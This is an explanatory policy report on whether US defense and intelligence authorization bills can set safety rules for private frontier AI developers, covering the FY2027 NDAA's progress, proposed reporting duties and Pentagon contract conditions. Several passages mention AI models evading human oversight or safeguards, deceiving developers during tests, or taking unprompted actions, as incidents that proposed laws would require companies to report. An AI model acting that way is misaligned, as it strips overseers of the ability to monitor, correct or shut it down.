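# Whether US defense and intelligence bills can set safety rules for private AI developers

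## How defense and intelligence bills become law and whom they can bind

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law in which the US Congress sets policy and spending ceilings for the Department of Defense. Congress has enacted one for 65 fiscal years in a row. Because almost everyone in Washington expects the next one to pass too, members treat it as a "must-pass" bill and try to attach measures that would struggle to pass on their own. Some lawmakers and advocates now want to use it to set safety rules for frontier AI developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

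As of early December 2026, no general federal safety law binds private AI developers. Congress mostly regulates technology industry by industry. Drug makers need a federal agency's approval before they sell a new drug, but no agency has that power over new AI models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under agreements with their developers. Laws that cover every business, such as consumer protection laws, also apply to AI companies, and some states have passed their own AI safety laws, starting with California in 2025. President Biden came closest to creating a federal duty in 2023, when he issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to make developers report their largest training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Bills that would impose duties by statute, including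 the FRONTIER Act, have not become law.

### From budget request to signature

An NDAA begins with the president's budget request. For fiscal year 2027, which started on October 1, 2026, Trump submitted the supporting documents on April 3, according to the Congressional Research Service's status record, *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House and Senate armed services committees then each write a bill. According to Legis1, a congressional news and data service, the first House drafts came out on May 26, when the House committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, and its senior Democrat, Adam Smith, released proposals for seven subcommittees and a "chair's mark" for everything else.

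The full committee then amends the draft in a session called a markup. The House committee does this in public, usually over 12 to 20 hours, while the Senate committee does most of it behind closed doors. On June 4 the House committee approved H.R. 8800, its FY2027 bill, 44 to 12. According to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), members argued that day about matters such as the Iran war and how the Pentagon buys things.

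The House Rules Committee decides which amendments members may offer on the floor. Its "rule" for H.R. 8800, the defense bill, also waived points of order against taking up the bill, so no member could stop the debate with a procedural objection. The House must adopt the rule before debate can start, and on June 30 it voted the rule down, 198 to 224 (House Rules Committee Democrats, *H.R. 8800*, 2026). *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reported that the rule the House later adopted included language to attach the SAVE America Act, a bill on voter identification, before the defense bill went to the Senate. The House passed H.R. 8800 on July 22 by 216 to 212.

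Debate on each amendment is short. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*, a floor guide for members, lists up to 10 minutes for an amendment considered alone and up to 40 minutes in total for amendments that leaders have grouped into a bloc. A modest AI amendment in a large bloc could therefore pass with almost no debate.

The Senate has no equivalent of the House rule. Unless senators unanimously agree to end debate, the majority leader needs 60 votes to end it, including debate on whether to take up the bill. To save time, committee leaders bundle amendments that few people oppose into a "manager's package". Roger Wicker, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, filed one for the FY2026 bill, according to Roll Call's *Nomination rules, defense policy headline the week in Congress* (2025).

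Both chambers must then pass the same text. The formal way to reconcile their versions is a conference committee, made up of members from each chamber. In recent years, the leaders of the two armed services committees have more often settled the text in private talks, involving party leaders on the hardest points. They publish the agreed text, insert it into a bill that is already partway through Congress, and bring it to each chamber for a vote with little or no room for amendment. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* (2026) traces that year's law from two bills, H.R. 3838 in the House and S. 2296 in the Senate, to Public Law 119-60. The final text passed under a third number, S. 1071, which was originally an unrelated bill to remove a man's remains from a national cemetery in Texas.

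Finally, the president signs or vetoes the bill. Trump vetoed the FY2021 act in December 2020, partly because it did not repeal a legal protection for online platforms, and Congress overrode him on New Year's Day. Congress usually enacts the annual defense act after the fiscal year has begun, and since fiscal 1977 the average delay has been 45 days, by Legis1's count.

### The intelligence bill, and the money

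The House and Senate intelligence committees write a separate intelligence authorization act each year, which sets policy for the CIA, the National Security Agency and the other intelligence agencies. The act seldom gets much floor time, so leaders often fold it into the NDAA. In September 2025, Roll Call reported that Senate leaders appeared to be trying to do this with both the intelligence and State Department authorizations, and the intelligence act did become part of the FY2026 NDAA. The intelligence committees can therefore also add AI provisions to the NDAA, and these become law in the same way as provisions written by the armed services committees.

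The NDAA is strictly an authorization bill, though headlines often call it a spending bill, as Lee's did. An authorization sets out what a department may or must do and how much Congress thinks the work should cost. An appropriation supplies the legal authority to spend. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on the NDAA process states that the act gives no budget authority, though it has been a fairly reliable guide to what Congress later funds. For example, S. 4784, the Senate's NDAA, sets a military pay raise of 3.6 percent for 2027. A separate bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, supplies the money for the raise within a total of nearly $1.1 trillion.

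So an NDAA can create an AI testing office that never gets a budget. A legal duty on a private company needs no appropriation to take effect, although the government still needs paid staff to enforce it.

### One rule, written three ways

Whether a defense bill can "regulate AI" depends mostly on how the provision is worded, especially on who it says "shall" act. Suppose Congress wanted to require that stolen model weights be reported within 72 hours. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without its maker. Congress could write the rule as an order to a department (an agency directive), a term of sale to the government (a contract condition), or an obligation on companies whether or not they sell to the government (a direct duty).

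| | Invented text | Who must obey | Penalty | Who escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency directive | *Within 180 days, the Secretary of Defense shall send Congress a plan for receiving reports of stolen model weights within 72 hours.* | The Secretary of Defense | No fine; Congress can hold hearings or hold back money | Every company |
| Contract condition | *The Secretary of Defense may buy a frontier AI model only if the contract obliges its developer to report stolen model weights within 72 hours.* | The Secretary, in writing contracts, and each developer that signs one | Lost payments, a canceled contract, possible exclusion from later ones | Every developer that does not sell to the Pentagon |
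| Direct duty | *A frontier AI developer shall report stolen model weights to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, or pay up to $1 million for each day of delay.* | Every company that fits the definition | A fine that the government can collect through the courts | Companies outside the definition, and foreign ones beyond the reach of US courts |

Only the last of the three would require anything of a developer that does no business with the government, though a press release could describe any of them as "Congress acts on AI theft".

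The directive is the weakest of them as a rule for companies, and its force depends on the department's willingness to comply. Congress has some leverage, since it can freeze part of an office's budget until a late report arrives. But *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreement between lawmakers and the Pentagon. A softer version of the directive appears in the report that each committee publishes alongside its bill. These reports contain "items of special interest", which are easy to mistake for law but cannot bind an AI company. Some items tell the department to do something, while others only give the committee's opinion. A second *Defense Primer* from the Congressional Research Service, a guide to reading these texts, explains that agencies generally follow the instructions even though they are not legally binding.

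When the president signs a bill directing an agency to issue regulations, that directive binds only the agency. Its effect on companies depends on the regulation that follows and on how much power Congress gave the agency. For instance, the FY2013 NDAA required the Pentagon to set up procedures for certain contractors to report breaches of their computer networks. The Pentagon then wrote a contract clause that gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident, so the duty to report reached them as a condition of their contracts.

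A contract condition gives the government strong remedies against a company that signs. The company can lose the work, and if it knowingly conceals a breach while billing the government, it can be sued for triple damages under the False Claims Act. But a developer can avoid the condition by declining to sell to the government. If it sells through a cloud company, the Pentagon's contract is with that company, and the developer is bound only if the clause requires the cloud company to pass the term down to its suppliers. The clause must also specify whether it covers theft from the developer's ordinary commercial servers or only theft involving the military's copy of the model.

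The reach of a direct duty depends mostly on how the bill defines who is covered. If Congress sets the threshold at a certain amount of computing power used in training, a company just below it doesn't have to report, however dangerous its model. This particular rule also wouldn't affect a developer that publishes its weights for anyone to download, even if it met the definition, because there would be nothing left to steal. The provision also needs an enforcer. If it sets no fine and makes no official responsible, a company has a legal obligation but little reason to fear breaking it.

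An NDAA can legally impose a direct duty, because once signed it is a statute like any other. The official title of H.R. 8800, in GovInfo's *H.R. 8800 (EH)* (2026), lists military activities, construction and nuclear programs and then adds "and for other purposes". Congress used that latitude in the FY2021 act, which included the Corporate Transparency Act. It ordered tens of millions of mostly small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them or face daily fines. Most of those companies had nothing to do with defense. Being passed in a defense bill did not protect the rule afterward, though. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies by regulation, leaving the duty to apply only to a small number of foreign ones.

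The harder obstacles are political and procedural, starting with the rules on which committee may handle a subject and which amendments count as relevant to a bill.

### Where the FY2027 bill stands

Congress is expected, but not required, to pass a "must-pass" bill, and in 2026 votes to advance the defense bill failed in both chambers. Two weeks after the House voted down its first rule, Senate Democrats blocked S. 4784 over the Iran war, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026). The July 14 vote to take up the bill was 50 to 46, ten votes short of the number needed. Majority Leader John Thune kept the option of a second vote, but the Senate had taken no further action by September 1, according to Legis1.

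Thune's December plan avoids that vote. On December 3 he filed a motion to advance a shell bill, an existing measure whose text the Senate can replace, to carry the NDAA together with a stopgap that would keep the government funded past December 11. He told reporters the defense bill could pass "if we have a legislative vehicle for it to ride on". *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) lists three unresolved issues, none about AI: a possible ban on money for offensive operations against Iran, the size of the defense budget, and whether Trump and House Republicans would accept the deal.

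The negotiators did not reach an agreement over the following weekend. On the morning of Monday, December 7, Cohen (2026) wrote in *BGOV Budget* that the text was likely to come out that day and that the Senate would hold a test vote on the shell, H.R. 2913, that evening. House Republican leaders instead preferred to pass a stopgap by itself first and perhaps take up the NDAA the week after, in a package with the farm bill, according to the Politico report in Political Wire's *Thune Eyes ‘Megadeal’ as Shutdown Looms* (2026).

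The full Senate never took up S. 4784, so senators have not amended it on the floor. A direct duty on AI developers could therefore reach the negotiated bill only from the House-passed bill, the Senate committee's bill or an addition agreed to by the leaders of both parties. The NDAA can pass after December 11 without legal consequence, because that deadline applies to government funding. The firmer deadline is January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends and its unfinished bills lapse. Democrats are set to take control of the House then, so a defense bill that missed the date would have to start again under new committee chairs.

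## The case for regulating AI developers through defense and intelligence bills

Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, Congress has passed most of its AI legislation in the annual defense act, as Kraus noted in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (2026). The act therefore seems a natural place for a safety rule for AI developers, though the people who recommend it by name mostly want it for other purposes, usually to limit the Pentagon's own use of AI or the sale of advanced chips to China.

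### Who has asked for what

Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) make the most direct case for using the defense bill. In *The NDAA*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, they call the bill a "key opportunity for AI legislation" because it passes every year and they expected few other bills to be available in an election year. They add that Congress has used it for much more than running the military. The Nunn-Lugar program, which helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle nuclear weapons, began as a proposed amendment to a defense bill. Still, the AI provisions they analyze direct the Pentagon to act or, in one case, lead to security terms for its contractors.

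Advocacy groups have made narrower requests. In a June letter, the leaders of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Alliance for Secure AI and the AI Policy Network told the armed services committees that this year's bill was "the right place" for a rule keeping humans in control of lethal decisions (Carson, Steinhauser and Beall, 2026). The Center for American Progress also wants the bill to limit military AI, as it argues in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. In *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026), FDD Action announced a letter in which more than 20 security experts, former officials and heads of advocacy groups asked congressional leaders to add five export-control provisions.

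Senators Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, submitted an amendment to the defense bill on July 13 that concerns AI developers themselves. It would let AI companies share information about security risks and agree to delay a risky model without breaking antitrust law. The amendment appears in the Congressional Record (2026), on the pages that open with *Senate Resolution 801*. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, had offered a similar exemption to the House version of the bill, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Companies would not have to use the exemption under either proposal.

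Ten days later the senators introduced the exemption as a separate bill, with Representatives Latta and Whitesides. Senator Adam Schiff's office published endorsements from Google and from AI safety groups such as Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Senator Jim Banks's office added praise from people at the Heritage Foundation and other conservative organizations in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). None of these endorsers mentions the defense act, so they count only as supporters of the exemption.

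Mark Beall, who signed the June letter, asked for autonomous-weapons rules in the defense act. He endorsed the antitrust bill without saying how Congress should pass it. He also backed a separate House bill that would make developers report dangerous incidents. He did not ask for the reporting duty to go in a defense bill in any of these three cases, so together they don't show that he wants it there.

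### The argument and its premises

No document named above contains a full case for putting developers' duties in a defense bill, but together they supply most of the parts.

Congress passes a defense act every year, while general AI safety bills stall. Republicans and Democrats who disagree about consumer protection or civil rights can agree on countering Chinese espionage and bioweapons. The worst things a model might do, or help someone do, are security problems, and Congress already uses defense and intelligence bills to direct the departments that know most about these problems. Negotiators can also put a rule that would never get its own vote into a very long bill. A sponsor who wants a binding rule soon should therefore write it as a security measure and get it into the defense bill.

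The defense bill's record of passing every year helps a sponsor only if the sponsor's text is still in the bill when it passes. The FY2026 act cleared the Senate 77 to 20. But according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA*, House Speaker Mike Johnson had removed a requirement that the military's health insurance cover fertility treatment for active-duty troops, even though both chambers had passed it and the armed services leaders had approved it in their talks. An advocate can fairly reply that a provision in the defense bill needs only better odds than a standalone bill, and standalone AI bills have done badly.

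Some evidence suggests that presenting AI rules as security measures wins votes. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the AI debate after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Trump administration officials had spent the previous months dismissing security concerns about AI. The Republican majority on the Senate Armed Services Committee accepted text on autonomous weapons that largely followed a Democratic bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

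However, the premise holds only if some members would support a duty on companies when its sponsor presents it as security but oppose the same duty under another label. These examples can't establish that, because the content changes along with the label. Google's support for a bill that lets it talk to its competitors is weak evidence of how it would respond to a bill that could fine it. The security framing has also failed at least once. President Trump cited competition with China when he pressed Congress to block state AI laws, but he could not get the ban into the FY2026 act, the Washington Examiner reported in *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*.

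The premise about the gravest risks is easier to defend, since hardly anyone would deny that weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and stolen models are security problems. The Schiff-Banks amendment covers all of these. It also covers AI that substantially weakens people's ability to monitor it or shut it down, and AI that improves itself in ways that could lead to such harms. Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) similarly connects the FY2026 act's security provisions to loss of control.

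Loss of control is the hardest of these to call a security risk "on any view". If a model deceives its developer during a test and nobody gets hurt, an engineer could reasonably call that a product defect. Agreeing that something is a security risk also doesn't determine which bill should deal with it. Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the House bill that Beall backed, covers many of the same dangers and has companies report them to the Commerce Department.

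One argument for using these bills is that some safety tests require classified knowledge. A tester who doesn't know how to build a nuclear weapon can't tell whether a model's advice on building one is correct. The Energy Department's weapons laboratories have that knowledge, and the defense bill already covers the department's military work. The FY2025 act also provided for an AI Security Center at the National Security Agency, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024).

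But a civilian office could borrow these experts, so their knowledge isn't much of a reason to use a defense bill. The U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bipartisan bill, would have put a safety office in the Commerce Department and required the security agencies to lend it staff. The Pentagon might also be a reluctant regulator, even if it knows a great deal about weapons. Basumallik and colleagues quote a January 2026 memo in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

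The claim that a package can carry text that would fail on its own is the weakest of the five, at least for a contested rule. Negotiators do add unrelated measures, and the Washington Examiner's examples from the FY2026 talks include sanctions relief and housing policy. But Mike Rogers, the House armed services chairman, told the paper that additions go in when "the four corners of the committees of jurisdiction" agree, meaning the chair and senior minority member of the relevant committee in each chamber. For a rule on commercial AI, that would presumably include the leaders of the commerce committees, whom a sponsor might hope to avoid by using the package.

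Support from powerful politicians has not been enough to get AI provisions into must-pass bills when lawmakers disagreed about them. Late in 2024, Johnson and Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, were working on a deal to add an AI package to must-pass legislation, but nothing came of it, Axios reported. A year later, the White House wanted its ban on state AI laws in the defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Adding a provision to a larger bill probably helps more when the obstacle is a lack of floor time than when it is disagreement.

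### AI provisions versus duties on AI companies

Defense acts can carry AI provisions, and Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen in the FY2026 act alone. Most of those provisions direct the Pentagon, which is the armed services committees' ordinary work, so their number doesn't show that the next act could regulate AI developers. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, told Axios in *What's inside the Senate NDAA for tech* (2024) that the defense bill was full of AI provisions, but he expected Congress to deal with AI "on a committee-by-committee basis" and saw no "megabill" coming.

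Three proposals on incident reporting differ in whom they would cover. A House subcommittee's proposal for the FY2027 bill would create a program to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department, according to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026). Only Moran's bill would impose a duty directly on developers. It would require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department within seven days of discovering certain incidents, such as someone gaining unauthorized access to model weights or a model trying to evade human oversight. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a bill that falls between these two, which would have the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors.

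Other House members asked for even less. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (House Rules Committee, 2026), from Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, would state Congress's opinion that the government should work with frontier AI companies on research into controlling systems that might set their own goals. Another amendment, from Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, would order the Pentagon to review catastrophic risks from its own use of AI (House Rules Committee, 2026).

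The best support for the stronger claim comes from export controls on chips. Banks's AI OVERWATCH Act would require a Commerce Department license for each export of advanced AI chips to "countries of concern". The bill would impose a direct duty on private companies, and Congress has passed export law through a defense act before, in 2018. According to Rocco's *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, Americans for Responsible Innovation, the group Carson leads, endorsed this bill and two related ones and welcomed the news that the Senate's defense bill would include them. So at least one group that wants AI safety rules already accepts regulating private companies through a defense bill.

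The chip bills have not become law, however. On July 14, Senator Jim Banks's office announced that he had "secured" a place for the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate NDAA (*Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by his office, explained the next day that the act was in the manager's amendment. The Senate never voted on that amendment because it never took up the bill. Chips are also an easier case than AI models. The Commerce Department already licenses chip exports, and the act would write its current controls into law and tighten them. To impose a safety duty on AI developers, Congress would have to decide which companies to cover and which agency should enforce the rule, with much less existing law to build on.

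### Starting with a small rule

In a more modest version of the argument, Congress would enact one short duty, such as reporting stolen model weights, and extend it in later defense acts instead of passing a whole safety regime at once.

Basumallik and colleagues describe how Congress has gradually increased its oversight of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. The FY2024 defense authorization act required the Pentagon to brief Congress within 30 days of any change to the directive. The FY2025 act added annual reports, through 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the department approves and deploys. The FY2026 act required written notice each time the department waives the directive. Basumallik and colleagues suggest also requiring updates when a waiver lasts longer than expected, and they raise the possibility of writing some or all of the directive into law.

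Moran's bill could serve as the first step for AI developers. He wants to keep incident reporting separate from the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a much broader draft, because he thinks it would then win bipartisan support and pass faster. Beall agrees that a narrow bill may have better prospects, according to a summary of Reuters' reporting in PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). The broader draft, by the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, also contains a reporting duty, so an advocate of using the defense bill could offer negotiators a few pages of text that members of both parties have already proposed in some form. But Moran chose a standalone bill, and his reason for keeping the rule out of a larger package also counts against adding it to a defense bill, which is larger still.

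The autonomous-weapons example also involves a department that Congress funds and oversees, whereas AI companies could lobby against each extension of a reporting duty. Congress might also decide after the first rule that it had done enough. Basumallik and colleagues note that the FY2027 bill could include another attempt to preempt state AI laws. If negotiators consider adding rules for commercial AI, supporters of preemption could demand it in exchange for the reporting duty. The sponsor might then have to accept the loss of state safety laws already in force to get a federal rule that only requires companies to file reports.

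## The case for setting conditions on what the Pentagon buys

A more modest plan is to set conditions on what the Pentagon buys, which avoids the fight over whether a defense bill should regulate AI companies at all. The armed services committees write the Pentagon's purchasing rules, and hardly anyone disputes their right to do so. They could require it to buy frontier AI only from developers that accept certain security and reporting terms, without waiting for Congress to agree on a general law.

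Setting conditions on Pentagon purchases needs no new regulator. The Pentagon already has contracting officers, a long rulebook for suppliers and some experience of pursuing companies that break it. A bill's sponsor may also need less help from the commerce committees. For example, in June 2026 Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would add a reporting clause to the Pentagon's AI contracts. The Senate referred it to her own committee.

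The approach would also reach most of the leading American developers, at least for now. In 2025 the Pentagon made AI deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million, according to Mondaq's *AI implications in Senate and House committees versions of FY 2026 NDAA*. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to run their AI on classified networks. It left out Anthropic, which was disputing with the Pentagon how the military could use its models.

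### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

Gillibrand and Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act in October 2026. According to Vincent, the bill would give the defense secretary 180 days to issue regulations for companies that have Pentagon AI deals worth at least $100 million and meet other conditions.

A covered company would have to tell the Pentagon how it protects its models and who has access to the weights. It would also have to disclose any theft or sabotage, and past cases in which a model evaded its safeguards or took unprompted actions. At least every 90 days, it would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete.

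The company would have to report a new national security incident, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovering it. It would have to report a serious vulnerability or worrying model behavior within seven days of discovering that the issue is "material", meaning important enough to matter to the Pentagon. A company that was slow to reach that conclusion could report much later. Gillibrand's June bill is stricter because it also starts the reporting period when a reasonable person would think the behavior was likely to be material.

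The bill's security advice, by contrast, would be voluntary. If a contractor reported that 2,000 of its employees could copy its model weights, the Pentagon could recommend cutting that number to 50, but the company wouldn't have to comply. Vincent writes that the bill would use the Pentagon's purchasing power to help enforce safety standards, which somewhat overstates its effect, since it mostly requires disclosure. Still, if the Pentagon knows that a contractor's security is weak, it can ask for better terms in the next contract or buy from another company.

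The sponsors give different reasons for supporting it. Gillibrand told Vincent that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI "without commonsense guardrails", while Banks talked about adversaries stealing American technology. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, he raised concerns about Chinese nationals working at AI companies. A reporting rule can serve both purposes, which probably helped the two senators agree on one.

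The idea was in the Senate's defense bill four months before the sponsors announced their separate bill in October. Section 1634 of the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), which the Armed Services Committee sent to the full Senate on June 15, is titled "Insider threat reporting and voluntary guidance for large artificial intelligence contractors". The October bill's stated purpose is almost identical. On Fox, Banks described the reporting rule as something he had worked on in the NDAA. The October bill is therefore probably a copy or revision of the committee's section, although the wording may differ. The sponsors may have wanted a second route after the Senate failed to take up the defense bill in July.

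*Gillibrand Highlights Wins In FY2027 Defense Bill* (2026), from Senator Gillibrand's office, lists a requirement to report attempts to steal or compromise the Pentagon's AI models among her successes in the committee's bill. Because of the Iran war and the size of the defense budget, she still did not vote for the bill, which the committee approved 18 to 9.

In June, Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, submitted a weaker version to the House Rules Committee as an amendment. It would have the Pentagon issue guidance on insider threats to its AI contractors, whatever the size of their contracts, but nothing in the relevant subsection would require contractors to adopt any of it. The Pentagon would assess the risks within a year and report to Congress by July 2028. Negotiators who disliked the Senate's mandatory reports could use this language instead and still announce a provision on insider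 threats at AI companies.

The House subcommittee's plan to track AI incidents inside the Pentagon (section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*) could complement the Senate's reporting rule. If Congress enacted both, the contractors' reports could go to people whose job is to analyze them.

### The security rules Congress passed in 2025

Congress has already told the Pentagon to put AI security terms in its contracts, through section 1513 of the FY2026 defense act, which became law on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 covers the Pentagon's own conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, it requires a security policy for the AI systems the department uses, covering risks such as poisoned training data and unauthorized access. GovWin's *Which AI Provisions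 Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* reports that the Pentagon had 180 days to write the policy, with a deadline of June 16, 2026.

Section 1513 has more to do with developers. It requires the defense secretary to "develop a framework" for applying cybersecurity and physical security standards to AI, according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). Basumallik and colleagues say that the framework must address insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by adversaries. The Pentagon must then amend the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), its rulebook for contracts, "or take other similar action" to apply the framework to contractors.

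Section 1513 covers contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the Pentagon, according to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*. That includes cloud companies as well as the developers whose models they host. Unlike the Banks–Gillibrand bill, the section is supposed to result in security requirements, but the Pentagon has to write them first. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, classifies the section as applying mainly to the government.

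The Pentagon also has a lot of freedom over how strict to be. Section 1513 directs it to weigh the security benefits of each requirement against how much it would slow AI development and deployment, so in principle the Pentagon could obey the law and still produce very mild rules. Basumallik and colleagues expect the department to favor speed, given Hegseth's January memo.

There is little public evidence of progress since enactment. The only date Basumallik and colleagues list for section 1513 is June 16, 2026, when the Pentagon owed Congress an update on its work. The update goes to the defense committees, so outsiders may never see it. In July, they still treated the framework as something to watch for. A developer reading the act today would know the subjects of its future obligations, but not the specific requirements, for example whether it would have to keep its weights on machines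 with no internet connection.

But the same act also directs the department to harmonize its cybersecurity rules for contractors by June 2026 and to identify requirements that are duplicative or apply to only a single contract, MeriTalk reported. AI companies could cite this instruction to argue against special terms for frontier models.

Even so, section 1513 is good evidence for the political part of the case. The idea of a security framework for AI purchases was in the bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in July 2025 (Friedman, 2025, *Senate policy bill orders cyber framework for AI procurement*), and it became law five months later. In the same negotiations, the White House failed to get its ban on state AI laws into the act. This fits the claim that the armed services committees have the most success legislating on the Pentagon's own purchases. It doesn't prove that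 contract conditions pass more easily, because it is only one comparison and the ban was far more controversial.

The Senate committee's FY2027 bill would go further, though its headings can be misleading. Gillibrand's office describes what appears to be Section 1654 as an order to develop a strategy for testing the Pentagon's AI for biosecurity risks. That would leave the department to decide later what, if anything, to require of suppliers, although the section's heading refers to "biosecurity procurement requirements" for AI models, which suggests a test that a model must pass before the Pentagon can buy it.

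### Breach reports and the Huawei ban

Supporters of contract conditions could copy two older rules. One is the 72-hour reporting clause that followed the FY2013 defense act. Under that clause, contractors must also meet 110 security requirements, written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, on systems that hold sensitive but unclassified military information. They must preserve images of compromised systems for 90 days and pass the clause on to subcontractors that handle the same kind of information.

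For years, most contractors assessed their own compliance, and some did it badly. In 2021 MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defense contractor, gave itself a score of 104 out of 110. A consultant later calculated the true score as minus 142. The company corrected the figure only after receiving a subpoena, and in 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act.

The Pentagon's answer to this problem is the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a program that checks contractors' security and requires many of them to hire outside assessors. The department only began putting it into contracts in November 2025, almost 13 years after Congress passed the FY2013 act. Section 1513 tells the Pentagon to build its AI rules into CMMC as well as the DFARS, according to Mondaq, so the rules won't have to wait for a new compliance system. But CMMC's history suggests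 that verified security at AI companies is unlikely within a couple of years. The Banks–Gillibrand certifications could have the same problem CMMC was meant to fix if the Pentagon has no way to check them.

The other model is section 889 of the FY2019 defense act, which Basumallik and colleagues describe as effectively banning the government from using equipment from Huawei, ZTE and certain other Chinese companies. Its first part, which took effect in August 2019, stops federal agencies from buying covered equipment. The second part, which took effect a year later, stops them from signing a contract with a company that *uses* the equipment as a substantial or essential part of any system, even if that system has nothing to do with the company's government work.

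For example, a software company with Huawei routers in an office that serves only private customers may have to replace them or give up federal contracts, unless an exception or a waiver applies. A contractor that finds covered equipment while carrying out a contract must report it within one business day. No law requires private companies in general to get rid of their Huawei routers, but those that want federal business have a strong reason to do so.

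An AI version of Section 889 could bar the Pentagon from buying models from any developer that fails to protect all of its most capable models, including those it sells only to the public. This would address the complaint that contract terms protect only the military's copy. But much of Section 889's influence came from covering the whole federal government. A rule written by the armed services committees for the Pentagon alone would put less money at stake.

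Checking for a Huawei router is also easier than checking for adequate security. A company can list its equipment and compare the brands with the statute. To decide whether a developer has protected its weights well enough, somebody has to judge how many people need access, how closely to monitor them and which attackers the company should be able to stop. Congress has already used the simpler approach for AI in section 1532 of the FY2026 act, which bans the Pentagon from using the Chinese AI DeepSeek and similar products. That rule limits which AI the military can use, but doesn't make American developers more careful.

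### What would happen after a theft

A hypothetical American developer has a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. At 9 a.m. on a Monday, its security team discovers that someone has copied the weights of its newest model from the servers it uses for commercial customers.

Under the rules in force in December 2026, the company might not have to tell the Pentagon anything. The 72-hour clause mostly concerns systems that hold military information, and these servers may hold none. The agreement also might not include the clause. OpenAI's 2025 deal was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible arrangement for developing prototypes. The DFARS doesn't automatically apply to such agreements, so the two sides have to negotiate a reporting duty and write it in.

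If the Banks–Gillibrand bill were law and its regulations were in force, the company would first need to know whether it was covered. A ceiling is the most that the Pentagon can spend under a deal, and actual spending may be much lower. When the Pentagon announced OpenAI's $200 million agreement, it committed just under $2 million. A rule that counted ceilings would cover a company in that position, but a rule that counted payments might not cover it for years. The regulations would need to make clear which amount counts.

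If the company is covered, its report would be due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, because the theft of model weights is a national security incident under the bill. Gillibrand's June bill has the same deadline and sets out a full procedure, which shows how such a rule could work. Its clause applies to any AI model the contractor develops, so it would cover a theft from the commercial servers.

The company would send its first report to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. It would have to describe, as far as it knew:

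- what happened, and when
- which model the theft affected, and how the thief got in
- whether the thief also took or altered anything else, such as training data, source code or safety systems
- the possible effect on military operations
- what the company had done in response, and whether it had told any other agency.

It would then have to send updates as it learned more. If investigators also found a serious flaw in the company's access controls that Monday, a separate report would be due a week later.

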